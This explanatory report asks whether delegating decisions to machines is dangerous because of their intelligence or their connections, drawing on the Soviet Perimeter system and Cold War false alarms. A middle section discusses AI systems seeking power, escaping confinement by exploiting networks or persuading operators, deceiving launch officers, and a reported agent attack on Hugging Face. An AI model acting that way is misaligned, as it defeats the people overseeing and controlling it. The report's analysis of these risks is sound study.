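# Does the danger of delegating decisions to a machine come from its intelligence or from what it controls?

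## The question, its terms and the main answers

People delegate many kinds of decisions to machines. A thermostat decides when to heat a house, a trading program when to sell shares, and a military warning system whether a radar echo looks like a missile. Debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concerns how intelligent such machines are, and in particular whether people could keep control of a system that matched or exceeded human intelligence. An older view is that the danger lies in what people allow a machine to control. If that is right, a device with almost no intelligence could cause harm on the largest scale once connected to something powerful enough. The automation in Perimeter, the Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, came close to playing this role.

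Two imaginary machines illustrate the difference between the views. The first is a program that answers hard questions in physics, medicine and military strategy better than any human expert, but its answers appear on a screen in a locked room and nobody acts on them. The second is a light sensor wired to a relay, an electrically operated switch. When the brightness passes a set level, the relay closes and sends a launch order to a battery of nuclear missiles. This second machine is less intelligent than a pocket calculator, but it can start a war, which the first machine cannot do.

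Few real systems match either of these two examples exactly. Somebody usually reads what a program writes, and a person usually has to act before a sensor's signal can launch a missile. The examples are useful because they separate cognitive ability from control, which real machines combine in varying amounts.

### Terms

The sensor and relay are a *simple tool*, an automatic system that follows fixed rules for one narrow task and does not plan or learn. The adviser has *general intelligence*, the ability to solve new problems across many domains, including ones its designers did not foresee. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. The adviser in the locked room is not an agent, but engineers could make it one by giving it those tools.

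A loose definition of intelligence settles the question in advance. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. His questioner replied that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin would then be the most intelligent people. Patel grants that he had in effect defined power. Under his first definition, an intelligent machine is necessarily a powerful one, so we could not ask whether its power came from its intelligence or from its position. This report therefore uses "general intelligence" to mean problem-solving ability only.

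A *connection* is the path by which a system's output becomes an action, such as a wire or an officer who does whatever the screen recommends. *Delegated authority* is the range of actions a system may take without a person deciding each time. This can differ from what the system is able to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how AI failures might reach an existential scale, points out that a system may have technical access beyond its formal permissions, or may sway the person who holds the permission.

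A *human decision point* is a step at which a person must judge and can refuse before the action happens. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the step offers real protection only if the reviewer has adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to say no. An operator who has four seconds and has never refused a recommendation does not provide a decision point, even if the organisation formally assigns them that role. A *false alarm* is a warning of an event that is not happening, and it is the most obvious way for the sensor and relay to go wrong.

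### Severe harm and existential catastrophe

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. A disaster can kill millions of people without being an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three endpoints. The first is extinction, and the second is a collapse of civilisation from which recovery is impossible, even if some people survive. The third is permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps in comfort, but have lost all meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of regaining it.

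The distinction determines how much an argument has to prove. For a sudden disaster, Sienicki and Sienicki describe a chain in which a hazardous process has real-world consequences, these spread on a large scale, intervention fails, a civilisation-wide catastrophe follows, and preservation and recovery then fail. Each step needs its own evidence. People live in many places and in very different conditions, so even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily reach everyone. Showing that a relay could launch missiles establishes the early steps. Whether the resulting war would end humanity's prospects depends on arsenals, targets, climate and agriculture, not on the cognitive ability of the device that started it.

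Disempowerment can happen without any single disaster. Institutions might hand one decision after another to automatic systems until nobody has the knowledge or organisation to take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may still be able to reverse it in practice.

### The view that the connection matters more

The case for putting the connection first rests on several premises, which come from writers with quite different concerns.

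It begins with the claim that an output does no harm until something or someone acts on it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest recent statement of this claim. In their 2025 guide to their essay AI as Normal Technology, they describe a long causal chain between gains in AI capability and effects on society, and they argue that both benefits and risks arise at deployment. Their original essay, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes it, proposes replacing the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence with capability and power. Capability is roughly what a system can do, and power is the ability to change its surroundings. By these definitions, the adviser is highly capable but has no power, while the relay has enormous power through its wire despite having almost no capability.

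In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor then make the stronger claim that many of the limits on a system's power lie in the permissions, institutions and physical resources around it, and that the system cannot overcome these limits by improving its own technical design. They regard the core of their thesis as a very weak claim, close to a tautology for anyone who shares their view of cause and effect. That is fair for the claim that a system needs some way to act before it can do harm, but much less fair for the claim that the outside limits will hold, which is the subject of most of the later disagreement.

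The next premise is that speed and irreversibility can prevent people from correcting a machine, even a stupid one. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) was responding to people who believed that humans can always intervene in a machine they have made. He observed that, over a limited range, machines act far faster and more precisely than people, so they can outdo people at a task without being more intelligent. People may understand what the machine did only long after it has finished, when their criticism, though still possible in theory, comes too late to matter.

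Wiener added that being able to stop a machine is not enough if nobody knows in time that it needs stopping. People act by feedback, observing the result of each action and adjusting the next. He compared the operator's situation to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand, having lost the sense of where their body is. From this Wiener drew his best-known conclusion, that anyone who starts a fast and irrevocable process had better be sure that the purpose put into the machine is the one they really want. His examples were a bottle factory set to maximise production, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, and nuclear war. He expected learning machines to take over the pushing of the nuclear button, and he thought that automata which did not learn were "probably already in use" in that field.

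A further premise is that people would attach a limited machine to something important. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity*, argued that they do so gradually and for good reasons. People use calculators for long arithmetic and satellite systems for navigation. A doctor who overrules a diagnostic program with a better record than any human diagnostician risks a malpractice suit. Each step is sensible, and Dennett thought that together they put civilisation on autopilot. He saw no harm in this as long as people kept their own skills and did not deceive themselves about what the machines understood, but he expected both conditions to fail. People have credited programs with understanding since Eliza, a very simple conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, and unused skills decay. He concluded that the real danger was "clueless machines being ceded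 authority far beyond their competence".

Dennett was writing about dependence in general, not weapons, and his example of sudden disaster was a crash of the internet followed by panic. The machines he described are mostly better than people at their narrow tasks, so he worried less about wrong outputs than about people asking for more than a machine can do, or having nothing to fall back on when it stops. His argument fits the gradual route to disempowerment better than it fits the relay.

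Together, the premises support the conclusion that a machine of any cognitive level becomes dangerous when people give it a fast, irreversible way to take grave action with no effective human decision point. In practice, this means not giving computers the ability to launch devastating weapons, as the digital-rights group EFF advises. EFF also notes that in the familiar stories the computer either launches the weapons itself or convinces people that an attack is under way, and it asks for safeguards that would stop an AI system from imitating a genuine launch order. Removing a computer's direct control of weapons is therefore not enough if it can still deceive the officer who launches them.

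People who hold this view differ in how alarmed they are. Dennett thought civilisation was close to giving up control. Narayanan and Kapoor start from a similar account of where danger arises but are calmer, because people can intervene at many stages between a capability and its effects. Wladawsky-Berger reports the same expectation, that control will rest primarily with people and organisations and that a growing share of human work will be directing AI.

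### An expression for effective power

Sienicki and Sienicki gather these considerations into a single expression:

effective power = F(**c**, a, r, d, k; η)

The symbols stand for the following.

- **c** is the set of relevant cognitive abilities, such as prediction, reasoning and planning. It is in bold because it is a list of abilities and not one score.
- a is autonomy, the extent to which the system selects and carries out actions without supervision. It belongs to the whole deployment, including the software around a model.
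- r is access to resources: computation, data, money, tools, infrastructure and the help of people.
- d is delegated authority.
- k is coordination and coupling, meaning how far the system works together with others or shares dependencies with them, so that effects pass from one to the next.
- η (the Greek letter eta) is the surrounding environment, with its institutions and controls.

For the adviser, *c* is very high, while *a* and *d* are close to zero. For the sensor and relay, *c* is close to zero and *d* is near its maximum.

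The letter F means only that effective power depends on these factors in some way. Sienicki and Sienicki say they have neither calibrated the expression nor specified the form of the relationship, so it cannot be used to calculate a risk. They also deny that every factor must be present, or that raising one always raises the danger. Coordination, for example, can strengthen oversight as well as spread failures. The expression therefore cannot establish that authority outweighs intelligence, but it does show why a test of cognitive ability alone is a poor measure of danger, since such a test covers only one of the six inputs.

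The expression also allows one input to affect another. If a system with high *c* can increase its own *r* or *d*, people no longer set its intelligence and control independently. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for this when they write that some deployments may let a system obtain further resources, so its limits on the first day are incomplete evidence about its limits later.

### The objection that simple tools are predictable

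Critics of the connection view can accept that the relay is dangerous and still deny that the serious danger comes from simple tools. A simple tool follows fixed rules, so engineers can list every input it accepts, test the output for each, limit what it can trigger and fit an off switch. The relay cannot plan a way round the switch. If it fails, it fails the same way each time, and the engineers can correct the fault.

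The essay Keep The Future Human bases a policy on this idea. It recommends "Tool AI", meaning systems that people can control, as an alternative to machines that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. The essay describes narrower systems as "probably, in principle" manageable. These include auction-bidding bots, which are autonomous, and AlphaGo, the highly capable program that defeated leading players of the board game Go.

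How much the objection proves depends on what is predictable. *Component predictability* means knowing what a device will output for any given input. *System predictability* means knowing what will happen when the device, its sensors, its users and its surroundings interact. The relay has perfect component predictability, since it closes above the set brightness and stays open below it. But its designers may not know what will shine on the sensor over the next thirty years, what a technician will do during maintenance, or how a rival state will respond to a launch. The rule in Wiener's bottle factory was equally transparent, but it ruined the owner because it did not include demand for bottles.

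Several of the same writers support this distinction with other arguments. AI as Normal Technology attributes the unpredictable social effects of cars and social media to the interaction between people and technology, which the logic of the technology alone does not reveal. Sienicki and Sienicki cite the engineer Nancy Leveson's point that poorly controlled interactions can cause accidents even when no single component has failed. They also note that when an off switch depends on people, somebody must detect the problem, understand it, decide and then intervene, and a launch can be over before anyone has detected the problem. Automatic limits can act sooner, but only against dangers that somebody anticipated.

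The distinction weakens the objection but does not refute it. An intelligent component leaves its surroundings just as unpredictable, and it adds behaviour of its own that nobody has fully tested. So simplicity does not guarantee that a tool is safe, but it is still plausible that simple tools are easier to make safe than an intelligent system with the same connection. Deciding between these two claims requires evidence of how simple tools have behaved once installed in complicated systems.

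### The objection that intelligence can obtain connections

A separate objection is that the connection view assumes people grant a system its connections, when a sufficiently intelligent system might obtain some that nobody gave it. The adviser in the locked room might do this by finding a flaw in a computer network, persuading the person who reads the screen, or earning enough trust that people extend its authority. Its skill at solving problems would help it get around its confinement.

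Wiener's views support both this objection and the view it opposes. He thought the nineteenth-century machines of Samuel Butler's day were far less hazardous than those of 1960, because they involved only power and not "a certain degree of thinking and communication". He also compared the intelligent machine to an intelligent slave. Owners want a slave to be both clever and obedient, but Wiener held that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He wrote that as machines operate at higher levels, the dominance of the machine that Butler had foretold comes nearer.

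In the modern form of the argument, a planning system may seek more resources, continued operation and greater freedom of action because these can help with almost any task. It need not resent serving people. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version and stress that it applies only to highly capable agents whose objectives conflict with human interests, and does not imply that every capable AI must seek power. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, provides evidence on part of the question that had been theoretical.

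The sharpest disagreement is over whether the external limits on AI will remain outside its control. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that within two to ten years AI systems will begin improving AI systems in a self-reinforcing loop. The resulting models would be so capable that all present estimates of what AI cannot do would be irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems are not technical flaws that better design could remove. They also claim that people can control AI without first solving *alignment*, the problem of giving a system goals that match human intentions, and that such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

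A person can accept either objection and reject the other. Frequent surprises from simple tools would count against the claim that they are easy to contain, but would not be evidence about whether an intelligent agent can break out of its permissions. If intelligent agents always stayed within the access people gave them, that would count against the claim that they obtain new connections, without affecting how safe the relay is.

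### A rough calculation

A short expression makes the comparison more definite. It is a simplification made up for this purpose, and none of the works above contains it:

yearly chance of catastrophe ≈ occasions per year × chance of a wrong trigger × chance that nothing stops it

An occasion is any event in which the machine could produce the harmful output. The chance of a wrong trigger is the chance that, on one such occasion, the machine produces that output when it should not. The last factor is the chance that the wrong output then gets past every human decision point and technical barrier and results in the action. "Catastrophe" here means the grave action itself, such as a mistaken launch. To estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe, one would have to multiply again by the chance that the consequences are permanent, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no figure for that.

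If a year has n independent occasions, each with a chance p of a trigger and a chance q that nothing stops it, the exact chance of at least one unstopped trigger that year is 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ. This is close to npq when npq is well below 1. Real occasions are not independent, and the formula does not account for this. Alarms may cluster in a political crisis, when officers already expect an attack and are more likely to believe an alarm.

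The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the sensor meets ten confusing lights a year, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of closing the relay, and half of all wrong launch orders run to completion because no person can stop them. The yearly chance of a wrong launch is then 10 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 1 in 200, and the chance over fifty years is about 22%. If an officer is added who catches 99 of every 100 wrong orders, the last factor falls from 0.5 to 0.005 and the yearly chance falls to 1 in 20,000, although the machine has not changed.

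Suppose next that the adviser faces 1,000 grave questions a year and gives a disastrous answer to 1 in 10,000 of them. People hardly ever act on what it writes, so the chance that nothing stops a bad answer is one in a million. The product is 1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.000001, or 1 in 10 million. If engineers then replace the light sensor with the adviser, keeping the same ten occasions and the same unguarded wire, the result is 10 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. The adviser is ten times safer there than the sensor, because it makes fewer mistakes, but 5,000 times more dangerous than it was in its locked room.

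The competing views differ over which of the three factors intelligence changes.

| View | Occasions per year | Chance of a wrong trigger | Chance that nothing stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The connection matters more | Little direct effect; people set this when they delegate | Changes it, and often lowers it | Little direct effect; speed and human decision points set this |
| Simple tools are predictable | No particular claim | Raises it, because nobody can test every behaviour | Raises it, because an intelligent system is harder to bound and switch off |
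| Intelligence obtains connections | Raises it, because the system finds new ways to act | Raises it if the system's goals differ from what people want | Raises it, because the system gets round barriers |

Most of the dispute is about the last column. If three barriers fail independently, each one time in ten, the factor is 1 in 1,000. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), in which Narayanan and Kapoor extend their argument about misuse, favours defences spread across society over a single chokepoint for much the same reason. But multiplying the chances assumes that one failure does not cause the next, and an intelligent system that searched for weaknesses could defeat all three barriers by the same method. If its ability to find a route out of the locked room raised the adviser's last factor from one in a million to one in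 a hundred, the yearly chance would rise from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, even though nobody had given it a connection.

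## Perimeter, the Soviet system for nuclear retaliation

The Soviet Union built a machine called Perimeter that was much like the imaginary sensor and relay, except that a person probably had to approve the launch. Also known as *Mertvaya Ruka*, Russian for Dead Hand, it was designed to let Soviet missiles answer a nuclear attack even if the attack had killed everyone with the authority to order a reply. It entered service in 1985, and Russia apparently still operates it. Most public knowledge of it comes from interviews and memoirs, with very few documents, and the accounts conflict over whether human approval was required.

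### Why the Soviet Union built it

Very few people could order a Soviet nuclear strike. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a conference call between the top political and military leaders, and thinks the General Secretary almost certainly could not give the order alone. This protected the country against a rogue leader or officer. But an enemy who destroyed Moscow in the first minutes of a war, in what strategists call a *decapitating strike*, might prevent any retaliation.

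In the late 1960s, a government commission recommended that the Soviet Union plan to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, which made it pressing to ensure that the means of giving orders would survive. In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), a general recalls a 1972 briefing which estimated that a hypothetical American attack would kill 80 million Soviet people and destroy 85 percent of industry. He says Leonid Brezhnev trembled when officers asked him to push a button, and checked with his defence minister that this was definitely an exercise.

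The Soviet Union also had no radars far forward of its territory, so it could not count on detecting missiles early enough for its leaders to decide before the first warheads landed. In *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, Thompson (2009) puts more weight on the fears of the 1980s, when President Reagan announced a missile defence programme and the United States placed accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet planners expected the missiles to leave them 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact. These fears may explain why the system seemed urgent, but they cannot explain its origin, because engineers were already flight-testing its rockets in 1979, before Reagan took office.

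### How it works

Thompson's main source was Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces who helped build Perimeter. The following sequence combines his account with *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a 2001 book that Podvig edited.

1. In a crisis, the country's leaders switch the system on and authorise retaliation in advance. At other times it lies dormant.
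2. Sensors on the ground look for the effects of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, such as seismic shock, radiation and a jump in air pressure.
3. If the sensors register an explosion, the equipment checks whether any communication link to the General Staff, the highest military body, still works. If one does, and a set time passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down. Thompson puts this time at somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour.
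4. If every link is dead, the authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal layers of command.
5. If the launch goes ahead, command rockets take off. These carry radio transmitters instead of warheads, and for 20 to 50 minutes they broadcast the launch order and the necessary codes over the missile fields. Missiles in silos can then fire without any action by their local crews.

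The Soviet military rehearsed the last part on 13 November 1984. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes how a radio station in the Moscow military district sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which then launched from its silo toward a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual in them.

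The reasoning in this sequence is very simple. Let A mean that somebody has switched the system on, E that the sensors report an explosion, and C that a link to the General Staff works. Then

authority passes to the bunker = A and E and not C

Three yes-or-no values have eight possible combinations, and only one transfers authority. A few relays and a timer could evaluate the rule. The sensors can be almost as simple, since each compares a reading with a set level, although telling a bomb from an earthquake takes some care. The rule doesn't require the equipment to work out who attacked, with how many weapons, or whether the explosion was an accident. The difficult engineering went into the buried antennas, hardened silos and rockets that could deliver an order across a country under nuclear attack.

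### The dispute over how automatic it was

Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system. He wrote that thousands of warheads could launch automatically once the top commanders were dead or out of contact. A small team had to be present, but only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". Yarynich, however, told Thompson that if there had been explosions and all communications had failed, the people in the bunker *can* launch, and he stressed the word "can". The journalist David Hoffman likewise describes three duty officers in a deep, globe-shaped bunker who would have had to decide whether to launch. In a reply to a reader of Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), Podvig denied that Perimeter had ever had an automatic response.

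Separating the decision to launch from its execution resolves some of this conflict. Blair and the 2001 chapter both describe missiles that could launch without their local crews once the command rockets were in the air. Podvig thought Blair had conflated this with the separate question of who, or what, launches the command rockets. By 2007 Blair himself was calling the system "semi-automatic". The remaining disagreement is over whether the people in the bunker were meant to judge the situation or merely complete a procedure.

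In interviews after the Cold War, former Soviet officials contradicted one another about whether the system could launch missiles automatically. General Varfolomey Korobushin, once deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, said in 1992 that a system existed that would launch all the missiles automatically if its sensors detected an attack. General Andrian Danilevich said the same year that the military had considered automatic triggers and found them too dangerous. Vitaly Katayev, an adviser on strategic arms, said Dead Hand was "definitely operational" by the early 1980s, but not completely automatic. Viktor Surikov, who had helped run a missile research institute, said that engineers had designed an automatic version, but that Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev had rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, who later said such a system existed.

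According to the 2001 chapter, the command station in the rejected version would have waited a certain time after activation for an order to stop. If none came, the command rockets would have launched without further human action. This is the principle of a dead man's switch, which acts unless a person intervenes. Leaders could have cancelled the launch after a false alarm, but only if their order got through, and the planners recognised that they might be unable to stop the sequence once it had started.

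The best evidence that Perimeter was not fully automated is an internal 1985 document that Podvig published. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that nobody had given adequate attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system, which leaders would activate in a crisis and announce to the adversary. Perimeter entered service that same year. Someone in Belyakov's position would hardly have asked for a system his country had just installed, so Perimeter was probably not the system he wanted. Podvig concludes from the Soviet documents that the command system never operated in the automatic mode, but he adds that outsiders do not know how much freedom the crew of a reserve command post would have had.

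### What is known of its present status

Evidence about Perimeter since the Soviet collapse is thin. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* recounts a January 1997 letter in which Defence Minister Igor Rodionov warned President Yeltsin that the nuclear command systems, including the deep bunkers, were falling apart. Yarynich told Thompson in 2009 that Dead Hand was still receiving upgrades. In 2011 Sergey Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed in an interview that Perimeter was operational. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, warned in 2018 that it might become ineffective once the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles.

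The Moscow Times (2020) reported that Vladimir Putin had urged officials to keep upgrading the wider nuclear command and control network, however modern it already was. In the summer of 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to Dead Hand in a public quarrel with Donald Trump, who announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response. The arsenal that Perimeter might command remains very large. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) estimates that Russia has about 4,400 warheads for its strategic and shorter-range forces together. How the final decision would work today is not public, and the official pledges of human control discussed later in this report do not describe the bunker's procedures.

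### Whether it made a mistaken war less likely

The people who built Perimeter thought it made the world safer. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". If radar picked up what could be an attack or a flock of geese, leaders without Perimeter who expected to die within minutes would have had a strong reason to launch at once. With it, they could switch the system on and wait, because retaliation would still come if Moscow was destroyed. If no explosion followed, nothing would happen.

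This is a good argument when the alternative is launching on a warning alone, because an explosion on one's own soil is much harder to imagine or misread than a launch on another continent. Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) calls launch on warning the riskiest scenario, because strategic missiles take only 15 to 30 minutes to arrive and leaders would have to decide within a fraction of that time. Blair was alarmed by the doomsday machine, but Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND Corporation analysis of accidental nuclear war, cites him for the view that Dead Hand could be less dangerous than a Russian policy of launching on warning.

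Whether Soviet leaders would have launched on warning without Perimeter is less clear. In a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), Podvig translates notes by Gennady Khromov, an official who had worked on Soviet strategic programmes since the 1960s. Khromov wrote that leaders could order retaliation only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig infers that the false alarm of September 1983, which the duty officer Stanislav Petrov judged correctly, was less dangerous than most people believe. If he is right, much of the restraint came from a general rule of waiting for explosions rather than from Perimeter. Perimeter may still have helped, because leaders find it easier to wait if they know that someone can act after their deaths. However, Khromov's notes are one insider's testimony, and the 2001 chapter had listed launch on warning among the main Soviet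 options.

The timing also casts doubt on Yarynich's belief that Perimeter effectively restrained Soviet leaders during the tensest days of the Cold War, since it entered service more than a year after the false alarm and war scare of 1983. None of these accounts describes a real crisis in which leaders switched it on and calmed down as a result.

Any benefit must be weighed against the new mistakes that Perimeter made possible. Barrett maps these in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it. A mistaken launch through Perimeter requires leaders to believe they are in a crisis and switch the system on, the sensors to register something that looks like a nuclear attack, and the operator to let the launch proceed. Barrett suggests the false signal could come from, for example, a meteoroid exploding in the atmosphere or a terrorist's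 nuclear bomb, with a technical fault or cyberattack cutting communications at about the same time.

Meteoroids are a minor risk. Barrett cites an average of about one atmospheric explosion a year worldwide with the energy of at least 20 kilotons of TNT, somewhat more than the Hiroshima bomb. The area within 50 kilometres of Moscow is about 1/65,000 of the Earth's surface, so an explosion that large would occur above it roughly once in 65,000 years, and the system would also have to be on at the time. Explosions of at least one kiloton, of which there are about eight a year worldwide, would occur there about once in 8,000 years.

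The risk from a single nuclear bomb in Moscow is harder to dismiss. Slate asked whether an accidental or terrorist explosion could set off the missiles, and Barrett's analysis shows how it might. One bomb near the General Staff could meet two of the system's conditions, an explosion and a loss of contact, so they are not independent safeguards. The remaining condition, that somebody has switched the system on, also offers limited protection, because a terrorist or a third country might well strike during a crisis, when the system is more likely to be on. Podvig notes that the threshold for the preliminary command, which prepares the forces and authorises the reserve post, is "not prohibitively high" because it is not a launch order. Leaders may give the command more often if they feel it is safe.

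In such a case, the decision to launch would depend on the people in the bunker. Barrett imagines an official who has felt the blast and sees that the links to headquarters are down, but does not know that a bomb went off near Washington two minutes earlier. The console shows that all the conditions for an attack have been met. The official has about an hour to decide and no way of learning more. The official can refuse, but knows too little for this to be a real human decision point. Thompson suggested to Yarynich that any soldier trained to follow checklists would launch in that position. Yarynich answered that he could not say whether he would push the button.

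The United States dealt with the same problem using more people and less machinery. From 1961 to 1990 it kept an aircraft in the air at all times with a crew who could order retaliation if the command posts on the ground were destroyed. It also told the Soviet Union about the arrangement, so the aircraft could help deter an attack as well as respond to one. Perimeter was secret, so it could not deter an attack in this way, but it could still reassure Soviet generals. The American method also carried risks because, as Blair points out, it required giving some commanders authority to launch without the president. Perimeter was probably safer than launching on warning, but there is little reason to think it was safer than waiting for a confirmed attack and leaving the decision to better-informed people.

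### Whether a mistaken launch could be existential

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the RAND strategist Herman Kahn imagined a *doomsday machine*, a computer wired to enough hydrogen bombs to cover the planet in radioactive fallout. If it received a signal that an enemy was attacking, it would detonate them all, and nobody could stop it. Kahn used the idea to test the logic of deterrence. The machine would be close to ideal if a threat only had to be terrible and certain, but Kahn did not want the United States to build it because one mistake, or one reckless country, would kill everybody. Perimeter, by contrast, had no bombs of its own and could only pass orders to existing missiles.

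A mistaken launch through Perimeter might be larger than the retaliation the system's designers planned for. Podvig cites a Soviet estimate that about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an American attack, enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States. If the launch followed a false signal, nearly the whole alert force would be intact because no attack had occurred. The United States would almost certainly respond with its own nuclear weapons.

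The largest estimates of deaths come from famine, which could reach countries that no missile had hit. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) modelled how soot from burning cities would affect the food supply if it rose into the stratosphere, where rain would not wash it out and it would block sunlight for years. They ran six amounts of soot through a climate model and calculated the effect on four major crops and on sea fishing. In the smallest case, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons against each other, which produces 5 million tonnes of soot. The explosions kill about 27 million people, and roughly 255 million more have no food by the end of the second year. In the largest case, the United States and Russia hit cities and industrial areas with 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each, which produces 150 million tonnes of soot. About 360 million people die directly, and more than 5 billion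 starve.

The study assumes that international trade in food stops, that people eat half of the crops previously fed to animals, and that each country gives its food to as many people as it can keep alive and nothing to the rest. It also assumes that farmers go on planting the same crops in the same places, which makes the estimate too high if farmers would adapt. The study leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, damage to crops from ultraviolet light, and the breakdown of public order, any of which could make the estimate too low.

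The amount of soot is the most disputed input. Jon Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan in detail and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, leaving little effect on the global climate. Supporters of the larger estimates replied that the simulated district contained too little to burn. The dispute shows how much depends on the buildings under each warhead, but it concerned a regional war and does not show that a much larger one would be harmless. The largest case also assumes that all 4,400 weapons hit cities and industry, although real war plans would aim many of them at missile silos and airfields, where there is less to burn.

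Later work has concentrated on how the soot would affect farming. Yuning Shi and colleagues (2025), at Pennsylvania State University, estimated that 150 million tonnes of soot would cut the world's maize production by about 80 percent. Damage to the ozone layer could remove a further 7 percent of normal production some years later. Switching to varieties that mature faster would recover only a small part of the loss.

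Even the worst of these results falls well short of extinction. In Xia's largest case, a billion people or more survive, and Australia and New Zealand still have enough food. The philosopher Toby Ord relies on such places in *The Precipice* (2020) when he argues that a nuclear winter would be unlikely to kill everyone. Radiation is also unlikely to kill every survivor, because present arsenals, unlike Kahn's machine, are not designed for global fallout. Extinction would therefore probably require a further cause, such as a climate response much worse than the models predict, or a second disaster while the survivors are weak.

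Permanent collapse is harder to rule out, because nobody has observed a modern society trying to recover from losses on this scale. Survivors would have lost the trade that supplies medicine, machine parts and fertiliser, and much of the coal and oil that lay near the surface is gone. A war might also leave behind governments that did not want to restore what existed before. But the survivors would have libraries, livestock, domesticated crops and a great deal of metal already out of the ground, and the countries in the best position would keep working institutions. They would not have to start again from farming villages. The disaster would not be existential if society recovered, even if that took centuries.

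Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe through nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. In a forecasting tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023, the median specialist gave an 8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 0.55 percent chance that they would cause extinction. Forecasters with strong records on other questions gave 4 percent and 0.074 percent. Dividing one median by the other is crude, but it suggests that specialists would expect about one such disaster in 15 to end in extinction, and the other forecasters about one in 54. These estimates cover nuclear wars of every origin, and a war that began with a false signal in a bunker would be at the severe end if it set off both countries' full arsenals.

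## The false warnings of nuclear attack in 1979, 1980 and 1983

Unlike Perimeter, early-warning systems raise the alarm before anything has exploded. American warning computers falsely reported large Soviet attacks in November 1979 and again in May and June 1980, and a Soviet satellite system falsely reported an American attack in September 1983. The devices at fault were simple, yet their designers had not foreseen these errors. People recognised every alarm as false before it led to a launch. Scholars still disagree about whether the safeguards were good or the two countries were lucky.

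### How American officers judged a warning

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), gives the clearest public description of the American system. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars then tracked the missile. The two methods relied on different physical effects, so each could be used to check the other. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado analysed the data and sent the results to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, and to two national command centres, one in the Pentagon and a reserve in Maryland. The sensors that watched for submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to SAC and both command centres, so officers there could compare the raw data with NORAD's analysis.

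If a signal looked ambiguous, the duty officers discussed it by telephone in a *missile display conference*. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people and started steps to protect aircraft and command posts. The last stage was a *missile attack conference*, which included the president and had never been held.

The officers had to work quickly, especially when the warning was of submarine missiles, which could arrive sooner than land-based ones. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, described one such warning in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, he joined a threat assessment conference by telephone. One of three West Coast radars had reported, with high confidence, a submarine missile that would land 150 nautical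 miles off Oregon. The duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defence secretary but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom found it chilling to wonder how to use the four or five minutes that remained. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

### Exercise data in the live system, 9 November 1979

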